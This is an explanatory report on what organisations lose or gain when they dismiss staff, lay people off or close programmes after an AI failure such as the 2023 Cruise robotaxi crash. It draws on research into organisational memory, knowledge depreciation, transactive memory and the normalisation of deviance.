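# What Organisations Lose When They Restructure Sharply After an AI Failure

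## What counts as a sharp restructuring, and what knowledge is at stake?

In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), struck a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet. By mid-December Cruise had dismissed nine senior executives and was cutting about a quarter of its 3,800 staff (Lynch, 2023, *Cruise jettisons 9 more executives as the fallout widens*; Claims Journal, 2023, *GM’s Cruise Robotaxi Unit Lays Off 900 Workers*). A year later GM stopped funding the robotaxi business (Mathews, 2024, *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*). By mid-2026, according to The Information, GM had rehired more than 100 former Cruise staff, including senior managers who returned to their old roles.

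Many organisations respond to a serious failure by restructuring sharply. The question is whether this destroys knowledge that keeps people safe, removes the practices that caused the failure, or does both. GM's rehiring is evidence that the company wanted those people's skills again, but not that anything became more dangerous while they were gone.

In this report, a sharp restructuring means dismissals, large layoffs, the closure of a programme or the redrawing of teams within months of a failure. It excludes ordinary staff turnover and reorganisations that were already planned. Cruise's dismissals and layoffs clearly fit this definition, but the closure fits only loosely because it came fourteen months after the crash. Safety knowledge means what an organisation knows about how its system fails, which warnings matter and why its precautions exist.

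### Four moves, and what each can touch

Removing leaders takes out few people, but they know things that nobody else does, such as which risks the company accepted, what it promised to regulators, and whose objections it overruled. What knowledge is lost depends on the leaders' roles. Of the four departing Cruise executives whom Lynch named, three worked on legal or government affairs and the other was the chief operating officer. The first three probably took with them more knowledge of how Cruise dealt with officials than of how its cars failed.

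Mass layoffs reach further down, to the people who handle the system every day. Headcount is a poor measure of the damage, because the knowledge lost depends on who left. Cruise cut mainly commercial operations and related corporate jobs, according to *Cruise Cuts More Than 900 Jobs, Fires Executives* (Hope, 2023). The same number of cuts among engineers and test drivers would have removed different knowledge.

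Suspending a programme can stop the work that keeps employees competent, even if they all stay, so their skills fade (researchers call this knowledge depreciation). Closing the programme also disperses them. The owner may keep the code, driving logs and incident files, but has fewer people who can interpret them.

A company can merge or split teams without losing any staff. If it dissolves a central safety team and spreads the members across product groups, it still employs the people who have the knowledge, but it may lose the arrangement through which they found one another and checked one another's work.

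### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Tacit knowledge is what people can do or recognise but have not written down, and often cannot. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it in 1966, "we can know more than we can tell." People recognise faces and drive through traffic without being able to state the rules they follow. The sociologist Harry Collins, with Robert Evans, distinguished contributory expertise, the ability to do the work, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently about it with those who do. An executive who arrives after a purge can acquire interactional expertise by listening to engineers. That will not enable the executive to do the engineers' work, and it helps only while experienced engineers remain to listen to.

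A test operator sits behind the wheel of a self-driving car during trials and takes over when it errs. After some hundreds of hours, an operator may reach for the wheel before the car has done anything wrong, because low sun and a double-parked van have meant trouble before. The operator may not be able to state the rule behind that reaction. Ordinary drivers of semi-autonomous cars learn in a similar way. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), an interview study, describes drivers who worked out by trial and error what settings called "Mad Max" and "Assertive" meant on the road. One driver kept the car's following distance at its most aggressive setting because other cars kept cutting in at longer distances, even though Tesla had blamed that setting for an accident.

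Her habit might be sound local knowledge that the manufacturer lacked, or a risky practice that she and her neighbours had come to regard as normal. People learn both in the same way, through experience, and an organisation that dismisses its experienced people cannot easily tell one from the other.

Some knowledge is unwritten only because nobody took the trouble to write it down. The Society of American Archivists' entry on *institutional memory* defines the term to include the stories that explain why an organisation made certain decisions or adopted certain procedures. For example, an evaluator at an AI company might test models for dangerous abilities before release, using a rulebook that requires extra safeguards once a model solves 20 per cent of a set of tasks. The evaluator remembers that the threshold is 20 per cent rather than 50 because an earlier model scored poorly until someone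 found a better way to prompt it, and the margin allows for that happening again. If the evaluator leaves, the company loses the reason for the threshold, and a successor under pressure to release a model might raise it in good faith.

A paragraph in a file would have prevented that loss. *Health Care Analytics Challenges* gives a parallel from hospitals. An analyst can write down why a particular exclusion code in a dataset corresponds to transfers to hospices, but a junior colleague learns many of the dataset's other unwritten rules by working beside a senior one. Records preserve the first kind of knowledge fairly well but the second kind badly.

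Ford is an example, though its case did not follow a sharp restructuring. *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong* (Stan, 2026) reports the company's account that experienced workers left before they could pass on their knowledge to the automated systems meant to replace them, and that the tools then amplified weak inputs instead of catching design flaws. Ford rehired, newly hired or promoted 350 experienced engineers. According to *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026), they now run compulsory design reviews and reprogram the AI tools, and Ford rose in a year from tenth to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of initial quality. This explanation comes from Ford's executives, who also made other changes over the same period.

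### Where an organisation keeps its memory

Organisations keep knowledge in other places besides individual people. The standard account comes from a 1991 article by James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson. More than 300 articles had cited it by the time *What have scholars retrieved from Walsh and Ungson (1991)?* (Anderson and Sun, 2010) examined its influence and the criticisms of it. Walsh and Ungson defined organisational memory as stored information from an organisation's past "that can be brought to bear on present decisions" (quoted in Fiedler and Welpe, 2010, *How do organizations remember?*). In practice, this means the people, routines, structures and records in which an organisation keeps what it has learned. Walsh and Ungson listed five stores inside the organisation. In the table below, the examples are illustrative, and the last column is inferred from the definitions, not measured.

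| Store | What it holds | Example in an AI company | Moves most likely to disturb it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | What people recollect of past events | An evaluator's memory of why a threshold is low | Dismissals and layoffs |
| Culture | Shared ways of perceiving and thinking about problems | Whether engineers treat sudden braking as a nuisance or a warning | Removing leaders; mass layoffs |
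| Transformations | The logic and procedures that turn inputs into outputs | The steps from a logged incident to a software change | Closing a programme |
| Structure | Roles, and what they reflect about the organisation's surroundings | A reviewer with the authority to stop a release | Merging or splitting teams |
| Ecology | The physical layout of the workplace | Test operators and engineers who share a garage | Closing or moving a site |

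Helpjuice's *Organizational Memory and Knowledge Repositories*, a software vendor's guide to the model, adds a store outside the organisation, which includes former employees. GM drew on that store when it rehired people from Cruise. Organisations can therefore sometimes regain lost knowledge, provided that former employees are willing to come back and have not lost touch with the work.

The list is a classification, and it has less evidence behind it than its fame suggests. Fiedler and Welpe point out that the 1991 article cited no quantitative studies of organisational memory, and that little had changed since. They surveyed 122 people in firms with several units, mainly in consulting, finance, cars and electrical goods. Standardised procedures were associated with better organisational memory, and writing information down statistically accounted for the whole link. This fits the idea that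 written routines make a firm less dependent on particular people. But the survey covered functioning firms, so it cannot show how much of the memory survives when a quarter of the staff leave in a week.

Members of a group also remember who knows what. The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed the idea of transactive memory in 1985, at first to describe couples. One partner might remember the birthdays and the other how the boiler works, and each knows what to ask the other. Lewis and Herndon (2011) review the research and describe a transactive memory system as a shared division of labour for taking in, storing, retrieving and communicating information from different fields. They find the evidence that such group thinking affects performance compelling. The system consists of what each person knows and a directory, which is the members' understanding of who knows it. A layoff can damage both,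 while a reorganisation can damage the directory even if nobody leaves. For example, an engineer who used to ask a particular colleague about odd sensor readings may be moved to another floor under a new manager and have to submit a form instead.

Wegner's work with couples suggests the directory can be fragile. He and his colleagues expected couples, who already had an unspoken division of labour, to remember less when an experimenter imposed a different one. Couples then did worse than pairs of strangers given the same instructions. Couples in a laboratory differ greatly from a safety team, but the same mechanism matters when a company redraws its teams without asking how they actually worked.

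### Why organisations restructure after a failure

The most creditable motive for a sharp restructuring is correction. If leaders tolerated or hid a bad practice, the board removes them to end it. GM said that Cruise needed new leadership to rebuild trust and standards, according to Fox Business' *GM's Cruise cutting 24% of workforce, fires 9 execs*. Another motive is to cut costs. A company that has grounded its fleet has less work for its staff, and Claims Journal reported that Cruise's president wrote to employees that the layoffs were not their fault. Layoffs made to cut costs do not target the cause of the failure, so there is no particular reason to expect them to remove it.

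Regulators also add pressure to restructure. California had suspended Cruise's permit, and officials said the company had withheld a video showing the pedestrian under the car. A firm in that position may have to replace the people who dealt with the regulator before its cars can return to the road, regardless of what those people know.

A restructuring can also assign blame visibly. Connelly, Ketchen and colleagues note in *Investor Perceptions Of Ceo Successor Selection* that companies often fire the chief executive to restore investors' confidence, even when the executive was not directly responsible. After a failure of competence, investors welcome an outside successor but are indifferent to an insider or an interim replacement. In *Of Scapegoats and Signals*, Gangloff, Connelly and Shook (2015) studied companies that had misstated their finances. Appointing an outsider was associated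 with a positive investor response of 3.85 per cent, while investors reacted worst to an interim chief or no named successor. Companies could manage investors either by scapegoating or by signalling change, and did less well when they committed to neither. In research described by Fortune (2023), Hersel and coauthors used records of S&P 1500 companies and an experiment with hypothetical cases. They found that investors were alarmed when a board's actions didn't match its explanation, for example when it blamed an accounting problem on a change of computer system and then fired the finance chief weeks later.

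All of this evidence measures share prices, mostly after financial misconduct, rather than safety. It still matters here because it shows an incentive to appoint outsiders, the replacements investors like best, who are likely to know least about how the company's system fails. The gains also don't seem to last. *The use and effectiveness of top executive dismissal*, which pooled earlier studies, found that share prices rose abnormally when companies announced a dismissal but found no significant effect on long-term performance.

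### Two claims and a fair test

The loss view is that sharp restructuring destroys safety knowledge and so raises later risk. If it is right, accidents per mile driven or per system deployed should rise compared with those at similar organisations that kept their people. The rise should be largest where the people who left were experienced and had written little down, and old mistakes should recur. *Implementation of large, multi-site hospital interventions*, an interview study, linked high turnover to lost knowledge, repeated mistakes and the need to "reinvent the wheel". This evidence comes from hospital staff's accounts of ordinary turnover, and the study was about adopting better care, not accidents after a sharp restructuring.

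The clearing view is that sharp restructuring lowers later risk by removing the people and routines that sustained bad practice. If this is right, the accident rate should fall relative to the comparison group, especially for the kind of failure that the discarded practice allowed. Scholars of organisational unlearning, the deliberate discarding of old routines, have proposed many models of how this might work. According to *Recent findings on organizational unlearning and intentional forgetting research (2019–2022)*, new theories are appearing much faster than tests of them.

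Both claims can be true of the same company. A new chief executive might stop the company from hiding incidents, while the layoffs remove the people who could have explained them. The overall accident rate would then reflect only the net effect of the two changes, so it helps to look at types of failure separately.

A fair test needs to measure safety after the restructuring and adjust for how much the system is used. Otherwise a grounded fleet would look safe because it has no crashes. A programme that has closed can't be tested this way because it has no later record. The test also needs a comparison group of similar organisations that had a similar failure and did not restructure. These are hard to find because the companies that restructure tend to be those with the worst failures or the angriest regulators.

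A comparison of incidents before and after a restructuring must allow for regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose that 100 companies all run the same risk and average four incidents a year. By chance alone, about five of them will have eight or more in any given year. If the boards of those five dismiss people and the dismissals have no effect, the companies will still average four incidents the next year, a fall of at least half.

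When companies differ in their true level of risk, the return towards the average is only partial. A simple estimate of next year's count is

expected count = average + r × (this year's count − average),

where r is the correlation between one year's counts and the next. With an average of four, a bad year of ten and r = 0.5, the expected count is seven. A fall from ten to seven after a restructuring is thus no evidence for the clearing view, and a fall from ten to nine is, if anything, weak evidence for the loss view. Ford's recovery needs the same caution: Rogelberg reports that its 90 recalls in 2025 were the most that any carmaker had issued in a single year, and a record year is likely to give way to a better one whoever is in the design reviews.

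Disasters are also so rare that one year without one after a purge is little evidence that risk has fallen. A programme that has a fatal crash once in five years on average has about an 82 per cent chance of getting through the next year without one, even if its risk has not changed. Researchers can turn to near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, which are far more common. But they usually learn of near misses from staff, who may report fewer of them after just watching colleagues lose their jobs.

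## How does knowledge leave when people and teams go?

When a company lays off an experienced engineer, it immediately loses that engineer's skills. It may also lose track of who knows what and why its rules exist, and some of the people it meant to keep may resign.

The loss view is right only if these losses are large and hard to reverse. Economists have measured similar losses in shipyards, aircraft plants and ambulance services, and their estimates range from almost total forgetting within a year to no forgetting.

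### How fast does experience fade?

The usual model of knowledge depreciation is

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t).

K(t) is the organisation's stock of useful experience in month t, and K(t−1) is the stock a month earlier. Researchers usually count it in units of output, such as ships. q(t) is the experience added in month t, such as the number of ships finished. The retention rate, λ (lambda), is the share of last month's stock that still helps this month. If λ is 1, nothing fades and the stock equals the organisation's total output to date.

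If production stops, q(t) is zero, and after n months the stock is λⁿ times its former size. A company that suspended a programme for a year would keep about 3 per cent of its knowledge (0.75¹²) if it lost 25 per cent a month, and about 54 per cent (0.95¹²) if it lost 5 per cent a month.

The figure of 25 per cent comes from the shipyards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships the United States mass-produced during the Second World War. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990) used monthly records from yards that built almost the same ship but had started at different times. They found that recent output helped a yard far more than older output. If experience lasted, a ship finished two years earlier would have helped as much as one finished the month before. A retention rate of about 0.75 a month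 fitted the records, which means losing about 25 per cent of accumulated experience each month.

In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Peter Thompson (2007) rebuilt the data from primary sources in the National Archives, allowed for changes in the mix of ships and tried other forms of the learning curve. The mix matters because a yard needs more hours per ship when it switches to an unfamiliar vessel, and an analyst who ignores the switch will mistake the rise for forgetting. Thompson's rates of forgetting were much lower than the earlier ones and "may well be zero". The researcher César Hidalgo puts Thompson's estimates at 3 to 6 per cent a month, in a passage from a 2025 book that kingcnut quotes in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. Even at 6 per cent a month, a yard would keep nearly half its experience through an idle year.

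Aircraft production provides a second test, with better records of each unit. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard analysed the labour used to build the L-1011 TriStar, an airliner that Lockheed produced between 1970 and 1984. The hours per plane fell as the learning curve predicts until the 112th, which took 226,000 hours, about a sixth of what the first had needed. The hours then rose, even as Lockheed's cumulative experience grew. Output had varied between 4 and 42 planes a year. When Benkard allowed for experience fading over time, the model explained roughly four-fifths of the variation that an ordinary learning curve had left unexplained. Benkard estimated that 95 to 96% of the stock of experience was retained from one month to the next.

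Benkard estimates that an idle year would raise the labour needed for the next plane by about 36 per cent. Only about 70 per cent of the experience carried over to a new version with a shorter fuselage, even though the same plants built both. The first plane of the new version needed about 25 per cent more labour than the established model would have. A company that rehires its old staff to build something slightly different should therefore not expect to get all of their former skill back.

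| Study and product | Monthly loss | Left after an idle year | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple, Liberty ships | 25% | 3% | 2.4 months |
| Thompson, Liberty ships (Hidalgo's figures) | 3–6% | 48–69% | 11–23 months |
| Benkard, L-1011 | 4–5% | 55–61% | 14–17 months |

Other economists doubt that Lockheed forgot even this much. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes work by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had analysed costs at McDonnell Douglas, a rival manufacturer. They added parts shortages, strikes and the grounding of aircraft already in service to the model. They included groundings because airlines with grounded planes may take spare parts from unfinished ones. With these factors, the model closely tracked the cost of McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 without any organisational forgetting. The estimated forgetting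 also shrank for the L-1011, but that evidence is weaker because they had no data on shortages and used a substitute measure.

They also looked at strikes, when managers took the assembly workers' places on the line. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal. This is reassuring about short absences, but much less so about dismissals, because dismissed workers don't come back and, after a failure, a board may also remove the managers who could fill in for them.

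### Does turnover explain the loss?

A stock of experience can shrink because people leave or because those who stay get rusty, and the model above does not distinguish the two. Benkard suspected turnover, and in particular a union contract that gave senior workers "bumping" rights. In a layoff, they could take the jobs of junior colleagues, who could then displace others, and a single job opening could move as many as ten people. Much of the workforce might still have been at Lockheed but doing unfamiliar work, as can also happen when a company reorganises its teams. But Benkard had no employment records to test this explanation.

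Argote, Beckman and Epple had hiring and separation rates for the shipyards, and found that these did not significantly explain productivity. This looks like a serious problem for the view that experience leaves with people, because yards with high turnover should then have lost more of it.

David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, offer a reason why turnover rates might not show how much knowledge a firm has lost. If one firm replaces a veteran and another replaces a recent recruit, both record the same turnover rate, but the first has lost far more experience. To measure the difference, a researcher has to know who left and what they had done.

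David and Brachet could do this for ambulance companies in Mississippi, where records named the paramedic on each run. They compiled each paramedic's history from 1991 and analysed about 140,000 emergency runs for injured patients between 2001 and 2005. They measured the time from the first alert to arrival at the hospital. Dispatchers sent the nearest available crew and patients did not choose their paramedics, so the best crews were unlikely to get systematically easier cases.

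The experience of paramedics who stayed kept about 77 per cent of its value to the company each quarter, compared with about 37 per cent for those who had left. After a year, about 35 per cent of the value remained for stayers and 2 per cent for leavers. David and Brachet attributed about 62 per cent of the companies' forgetting to turnover and the rest to fading skills. When they used only hiring and separation rates, and compared each area with itself over time, the effect of turnover almost disappeared, as it had in the shipyards.

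This is the best evidence here that departures themselves cause the loss, but it may overstate the share for other kinds of organisation. An ambulance company has to send the closest crew, so it cannot give a departed veteran's hard cases to another veteran, as an engineering firm might. These departures were also ordinary turnover, spread over years, so the data do not show what happens in a mass layoff. The loss could be worse there, because the people who could have trained the replacements may leave on the same day.

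The other 38 per cent matters for companies that suspend a programme and keep everyone. Each extra day since a paramedic's last injury call added about a second to the next run. For *Forgetting and the Learning Curve* (1989), Bailey taught paid subjects two kinds of task in a laboratory for four to eight hours and brought them back up to 114 days later. Forgetting could be considerable for procedural tasks, such as operating a computer, but negligible for continuous-control tasks, such as riding a bicycle. During a suspension, test operators may therefore lose less of their steering skill than of their memory of the steps to follow after a crash.

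### Layoffs that lead to resignations

A company that cuts jobs will lose more people than it dismisses. Trevor and Nyberg (2008), in *Keeping your headcount when all about you are losing theirs*, compared organisations in several industries and found that downsizing predicted higher voluntary turnover afterwards. Employees' weaker commitment to organisations that had cut jobs explained part of the link. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Layoffs That Don’t Break Your Company*, cutting 1 per cent of the workforce led to a 31 per cent increase in voluntary turnover the next year.

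The 31 per cent is a rise in the resignation rate, not a share of the workforce. If 10 people normally resign each year from a company of 100, about 13 would resign after it cut one job. The company would lose three more people than usual, on top of the one it dismissed. The effect cannot keep growing at that pace, so the figure can't be scaled up to a company that cuts a quarter of its staff. It also comes from comparing organisations, and employees may resign from a struggling company for the same reasons that led it to cut jobs.

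The knowledge a company loses depends on who resigns as well as how many people do. Those with the best offers elsewhere are likely to include some of the people whose skills the company most needs. Trevor and Nyberg found that the link between layoffs and resignations was stronger where employers had invested in career development, perhaps because this had made it easier for staff to find other jobs. The link was weaker where employees had strong ties to the organisation or thought its procedures fair. So how a company carries out a restructuring can change how much knowledge it loses, even if it dismisses the same people.

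### Putting a price on a break

Manufacturers had a reason to estimate these losses long before economists argued about λ, because a buyer who orders more aircraft after a gap in production needs to know what the next one will cost. In 1969 the industrial engineer George Anderlohr published a method for estimating the losses that cost analysts still use. *Production Rate Effects and Breaks in Production*, a guide from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, explains how it works.

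The analyst divides what the production line had learned into five parts, gives each a weight, estimates how much of each part the break has destroyed, and adds up the weighted losses. The numbers below are the guide's example for a six-month break.

| Category | How the learning is lost | Weight | Share lost | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | Workers leave or move off the line | 30% | 51% | 15.3% |
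| Supervision | Fewer supervisors remain, and some do not know the job | 20% | 19% | 3.8% |
| Continuity | The line moves or needs a new layout | 20% | 50% | 10.0% |
| Tooling | Tools break, wear out or go missing | 15% | 5% | 0.75% |
| Methods | Procedures change, or nobody wrote them down | 15% | 7% | 1.05% |
| Total | | 100% | | 30.9% |

A second step turns the percentage into a cost. Hamilton (2012), in *Closed Form Solution for the Production Break Retrograde Method*, works through an example in which a labour dispute stops production for six months. The first unit took 10,000 hours, and every doubling of output cuts the hours per unit by 10 per cent. The hours for unit number X are therefore

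hours = 10,000 × X^(−0.152).

The 15th unit took about 6,626 hours, so learning had saved 3,374 hours compared with the first unit. The analyst estimates that the break lost 29 per cent of that saving, or 978 hours. This raises the time for the 16th unit from 6,561 hours to 7,539, which is roughly what the sixth unit took, so the break has set the line back about ten units.

The method can also separate the effect of stopping work from the effect of losing people. Suppose the company in the guide's example kept its staff on the payroll during the break, and its losses in personnel and supervision were only 10 and 5 per cent (figures invented here for illustration). The total loss would fall from 30.9 to 15.8 per cent, and the setback on Hamilton's production line would be about six units instead of ten. About half the original loss would remain even though everyone stayed.

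Analysts choose the weights by judgement, so the decimal places suggest more precision than the method has. The five categories also fit a factory better than a safety team. None of them covers whether people know which colleague to ask or why a precaution exists. If a company merged two safety teams and kept all its staff and tools, an analyst using this method might put the loss close to zero.

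### When a group loses some of its members

Psychologists have tested the first of those omissions directly by training groups and then changing who is in them. In *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*, Diane Liang, Richard Moreland and Linda Argote (1995) taught students to assemble a radio, some in groups of three and some alone. A week later, all the students worked in groups without instructions. Groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and made fewer mistakes than groups whose members had trained alone.

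In a later experiment, which Moreland (1999) described in *Transactive Memory*, some students trained in groups and then joined different groups for the test. They had the same training as the intact groups but lost most of the advantage, so learning in company could not explain most of it. They no longer knew who in their group was good at which part of the radio, or whose memory to trust.

That knowledge was fairly easy to replace. In *Exploring the Performance Benefits of Group Training*, Moreland and Larissa Myaskovsky (2000) trained people alone and then gave each group written information about what its members were good at. These groups did about as well as groups that had trained together. A radio has few parts and each group had only three people, so a company should not expect a staff list to work as well for 200 engineers. Still, the result suggests that companies can avoid some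 of the damage from redrawing teams by recording who knows what before the teams break up.

Layoffs usually remove part of a team and leave the rest. Kyle Lewis, Maura Belliveau and colleagues (2007), in *Group cognition, membership change, and performance*, compared groups that stayed intact with groups that lost some members and groups made up entirely of people new to one another. In the groups that had lost some members, those who remained tended to keep the old division of labour, though it no longer matched what the current members could do, and performance suffered. In a supplementary study, the experimenters avoided this problem by asking the remaining members, before work began, to think about what the group knew.

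So a team that has lost two of its six members may go on acting as if somebody still checks the sensor logs. This is worrying for safety work because the people relying on those checks cannot see the gap. The remedy in the experiment took little effort, but it was tested in a laboratory with willing participants and no deadline, and it could not bring back what only the departed members knew. Studies of surgeons who work at more than one hospital suggest that even highly skilled individuals can depend on a familiar setting.

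Written procedures also protect organisations from the effects of turnover. In *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* (2008), Zeynep Ton and Robert Huckman followed the stores of a large US retail chain for 48 months. On average, higher turnover went with lower profit margins and worse customer service, but it did no measurable harm in stores whose managers insisted on the chain's standard procedures.

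This result fits what Fiedler and Welpe's survey suggested about standardised procedures and organisational memory, and adds a measured outcome. It also has an important limit for AI companies. Stocking shelves and serving customers are repetitive tasks that somebody at headquarters understands well enough to describe. A procedure for investigating a new kind of failure can only be general, so more of the work depends on the investigator's judgement. Well-run stores may also differ from the others in ways that Ton and Huckman could not measure, such as the quality of their managers.

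### Two cases from nuclear weapons

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995) applied the idea of tacit knowledge to an extreme case, the design of nuclear weapons. The designers they interviewed at the American weapons laboratories had detailed computer models, an enormous archive and decades of test results, but still described their work as a matter of judgement. Designers had to know when to distrust a model's answer, and they learned this by working beside senior designers and seeing tests prove their predictions right or wrong.

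Nuclear testing stopped in the early 1990s, and the experienced designers were growing older. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if a generation passed without design work, the skill could die out. Later designers would have the documents but partly have to reinvent the weapon. As evidence, they pointed out that countries that built a bomb after the United States generally took at least as long, although the basic physics was public and Soviet spies had obtained details of the American design.

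A project can also take a long time because uranium or industrial capacity is short, so the historical comparison is suggestive at best. Some evidence also counts against a strong version of the argument. In the 1960s the laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a design that the laboratory thought credible, though they did not have to build it. The dispute is partly about how much of the difficulty lies in design and how much in manufacture, which is harder to write down.

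Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. A plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it until 1989. When the government decided around 2000 to refurbish the warheads, it needed more Fogbank but could not make it. A GAO report, *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), found that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff with the relevant expertise had retired or left. The problem delayed the programme by about a year and cost about $69 million to address.

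The explanation from Los Alamos National Laboratory complicates this case for the loss view. According to the laboratory's article *Fogbank* (2009), engineers rebuilt the process from the historical records, but the product still came out wrong. The final material depended on an impurity in the old raw material, which a modern cleaning step removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered.

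If that account is right, keeping the original workers would have helped only in part. They could have described how they prepared the raw material, and might have objected to a new cleaning step because the old way worked, but they could not have explained why it worked. That knowledge was in the routine itself, and was lost when somebody improved the routine. An organisation that replaces its procedures along with its people after a failure runs the same risk, since some of the old steps may be doing a job that nobody has noticed. The Fogbank engineers did eventually find the cause, and afterwards understood the material better than their predecessors had.

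The cases show that documents and money can fail to replace experience quickly, even for an organisation that badly wants to recover it. Neither case was a sharp restructuring, though. The weapons programmes lost their people over a decade or more, mostly to retirement.

### Most of this evidence is about productivity

These studies measured outcomes such as hours per ship, hours per plane, profit margins and badly assembled radios, rather than accident rates. The ambulance study comes closest to measuring safety, because injured patients generally do better when they reach hospital sooner. But David and Brachet could not check whether patients of less experienced crews were more likely to die, because Mississippi did not systematically collect the necessary hospital records.

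Safety knowledge could fade faster than production skill or more slowly. Workers rivet a fuselage every day, but a serious failure may come only once in several years, so they get little practice in dealing with one. But people tend to remember frightening events, and investigators write reports about them. A restructuring may affect q(t), the new experience coming in, as well as λ. If the remaining staff report fewer near misses after seeing colleagues punished, the organisation learns less from each month of operation.

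The Liberty ships that gave the literature its most famous number also present a deeper difficulty. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) examined Calship, one of the largest yards, where output per worker rose impressively alongside heavier investment in equipment and falling quality. It measured quality by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to threaten its crew's lives. The published version (Thompson, 2001) concluded that the yards had achieved part of their productivity gain at the expense of quality.

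The depreciation model counts all of this as experience. Every finished ship adds one unit to K, even if building it taught workers how to get away with worse welding. *Managing Organizational Forgetting*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, argues that forgetting can be deliberate as well as accidental, and can help an organisation. The shipyards had learned, in part, how to build weaker ships faster, and the ships' crews would have been safer if the yards had forgotten it.

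## When can removing people and routines make an organisation safer?

Some of the Liberty shipyards' experience was worth losing, and according to the clearing view the same is true of many organisations. An organisation that has drifted into a bad practice teaches it to recruits, promotes the people who are good at it and judges new evidence by the practice's own standards. The people who would need to correct it are then the least able to see what is wrong with it. If so, more training will achieve little, and other people have to take over their jobs.

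### How a warning becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed much of this diagnosis while studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Her term, normalisation of deviance, means the gradual acceptance of a warning sign as normal because nothing bad has yet followed. *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (Vaughan, 2024) describes how shuttle engineers analysed evidence that a part was not performing as predicted and "reinterpreted it as acceptable and non-deviant". They ran tests, gave reasons and passed their conclusions up for review rather than ignoring the warnings.

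Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that the process starts with a single decision. If no harm follows, the decision becomes a precedent for later ones. Warnings that arrive in the meantime are easy to explain away. Sometimes a good result follows a bad one, and the engineers conclude they have fixed the problem. Some warnings arise in such odd circumstances that nobody expects them again. Others come so often that they look like normal operation.

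Suppose a self-driving team has a rule to stop testing if its cars brake hard for no clear reason more than 10 times per 1,000 miles. One month the rate reaches 12. The engineers find a plausible cause, change the software and have a better month, so they come to see 12 as tolerable. If they accept five small rises like this, of 20 per cent each, the limit will reach about 25, two and a half times the original.

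Vaughan had expected to find deliberate rule-breaking at NASA, but she told Davies for *Risk in the rules* (1996) that what she first took for violations were "actions completely consistent with NASA rules". Schneier's *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* passes on a more popular version of normalization of deviance, in which people get so used to breaking their own safety rules that they stop noticing. A board looking for someone to dismiss may find a trail of violations if people broke the rules, but it won't find one if they drifted into unsafe practice in good faith, and those people will truthfully tell an investigator that they thought the system was safe.

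New recruits do not reliably break the pattern. According to Vaughan, they may adopt a practice without questioning it, or object at first and then give in once they learn the reasoning behind it and hear that "this is the way we do it here".

This suggests an argument for sharp restructuring, though Vaughan does not make it. A company that replaces people one at a time lets long-serving staff train each newcomer in the bad practice. To prevent that, it would have to replace many people at once or remove whoever sets the standard.

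Vaughan herself rejects dismissal as the main remedy. She traces the drift partly to schedule pressure and partly to what she calls structural secrecy, in which an organisation's structure keeps the people who oversee it from seeing how serious a problem is. New managers under the same pressures may drift the same way. NASA transferred or retired the managers responsible for the Challenger decisions, and 17 years later it lost Columbia. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) criticised accident investigations in general for stopping at the person closest to the broken part, because the usual response is then to replace or retrain that person.

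Vaughan suggests that organisations bring in trained outside observers and replace them every year, before the observers absorb the culture too. That would provide an outside perspective without dispersing the engineers.

Vaughan's account of how engineers came to accept the warnings is unusually well documented, because she worked largely from records made before the accident. But a researcher who starts from a disaster sees the accepted anomalies that turned out to matter. Engineers running an experimental machine have to accept some anomalies, and many are harmless. Vaughan also notes that researchers know less about organisations that began to accept warnings in this way and then reversed course. Those cases could show whether replacing people helped.

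### Beliefs at the top

Management scholars reached a similar diagnosis by studying companies in financial trouble. Bo Hedberg argued in 1981 that organisations need to unlearn, or discard old knowledge, as well as learn. Paul Nystrom and William Starbuck applied the idea to senior managers in their 1984 essay *To avoid organizational crises, unlearn* (reprinted in Starbuck and Nystrom, 2006). They argued that senior managers' beliefs stop organisations from correcting their mistakes, and that these beliefs often change only when the managers are replaced.

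*Organizations as Action Generators* (Starbuck, 1983) describes how organisations create routines to repeat their successes. These routines direct attention to whatever their creators thought important, so the information that comes back tends to confirm that the routines are working. A budget line or a calendar date is enough to trigger many of them, even when there is no problem to solve. So if a company dismisses people but leaves their routines in the budget, the old practice may continue.

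Starbuck's main example is Facit, a Swedish manufacturer that employed 14,000 people by 1970. Its top managers regarded mechanical calculators as central to the business. Some engineers and junior managers knew the electronic revolution well, but their knowledge did not reach the top managers. Facit gathered information from customers who bought mechanical calculators but had no system for asking people who bought electronic ones. The top managers concluded that customers would switch slowly. Demand then collapsed, and Facit went through two years of losses and closures.

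Facit's old managers restructured first, closing typewriter and office-furniture factories to protect the calculator factories. After the board sold the company, the new top managers discovered that demand for typewriters was at least three times what Facit could make, and demand for furniture at least twice. Sales staff had been turning orders away. A subsidiary had already designed electronic calculators, but the old managers had declined to produce them. Facit recovered in less than a year.

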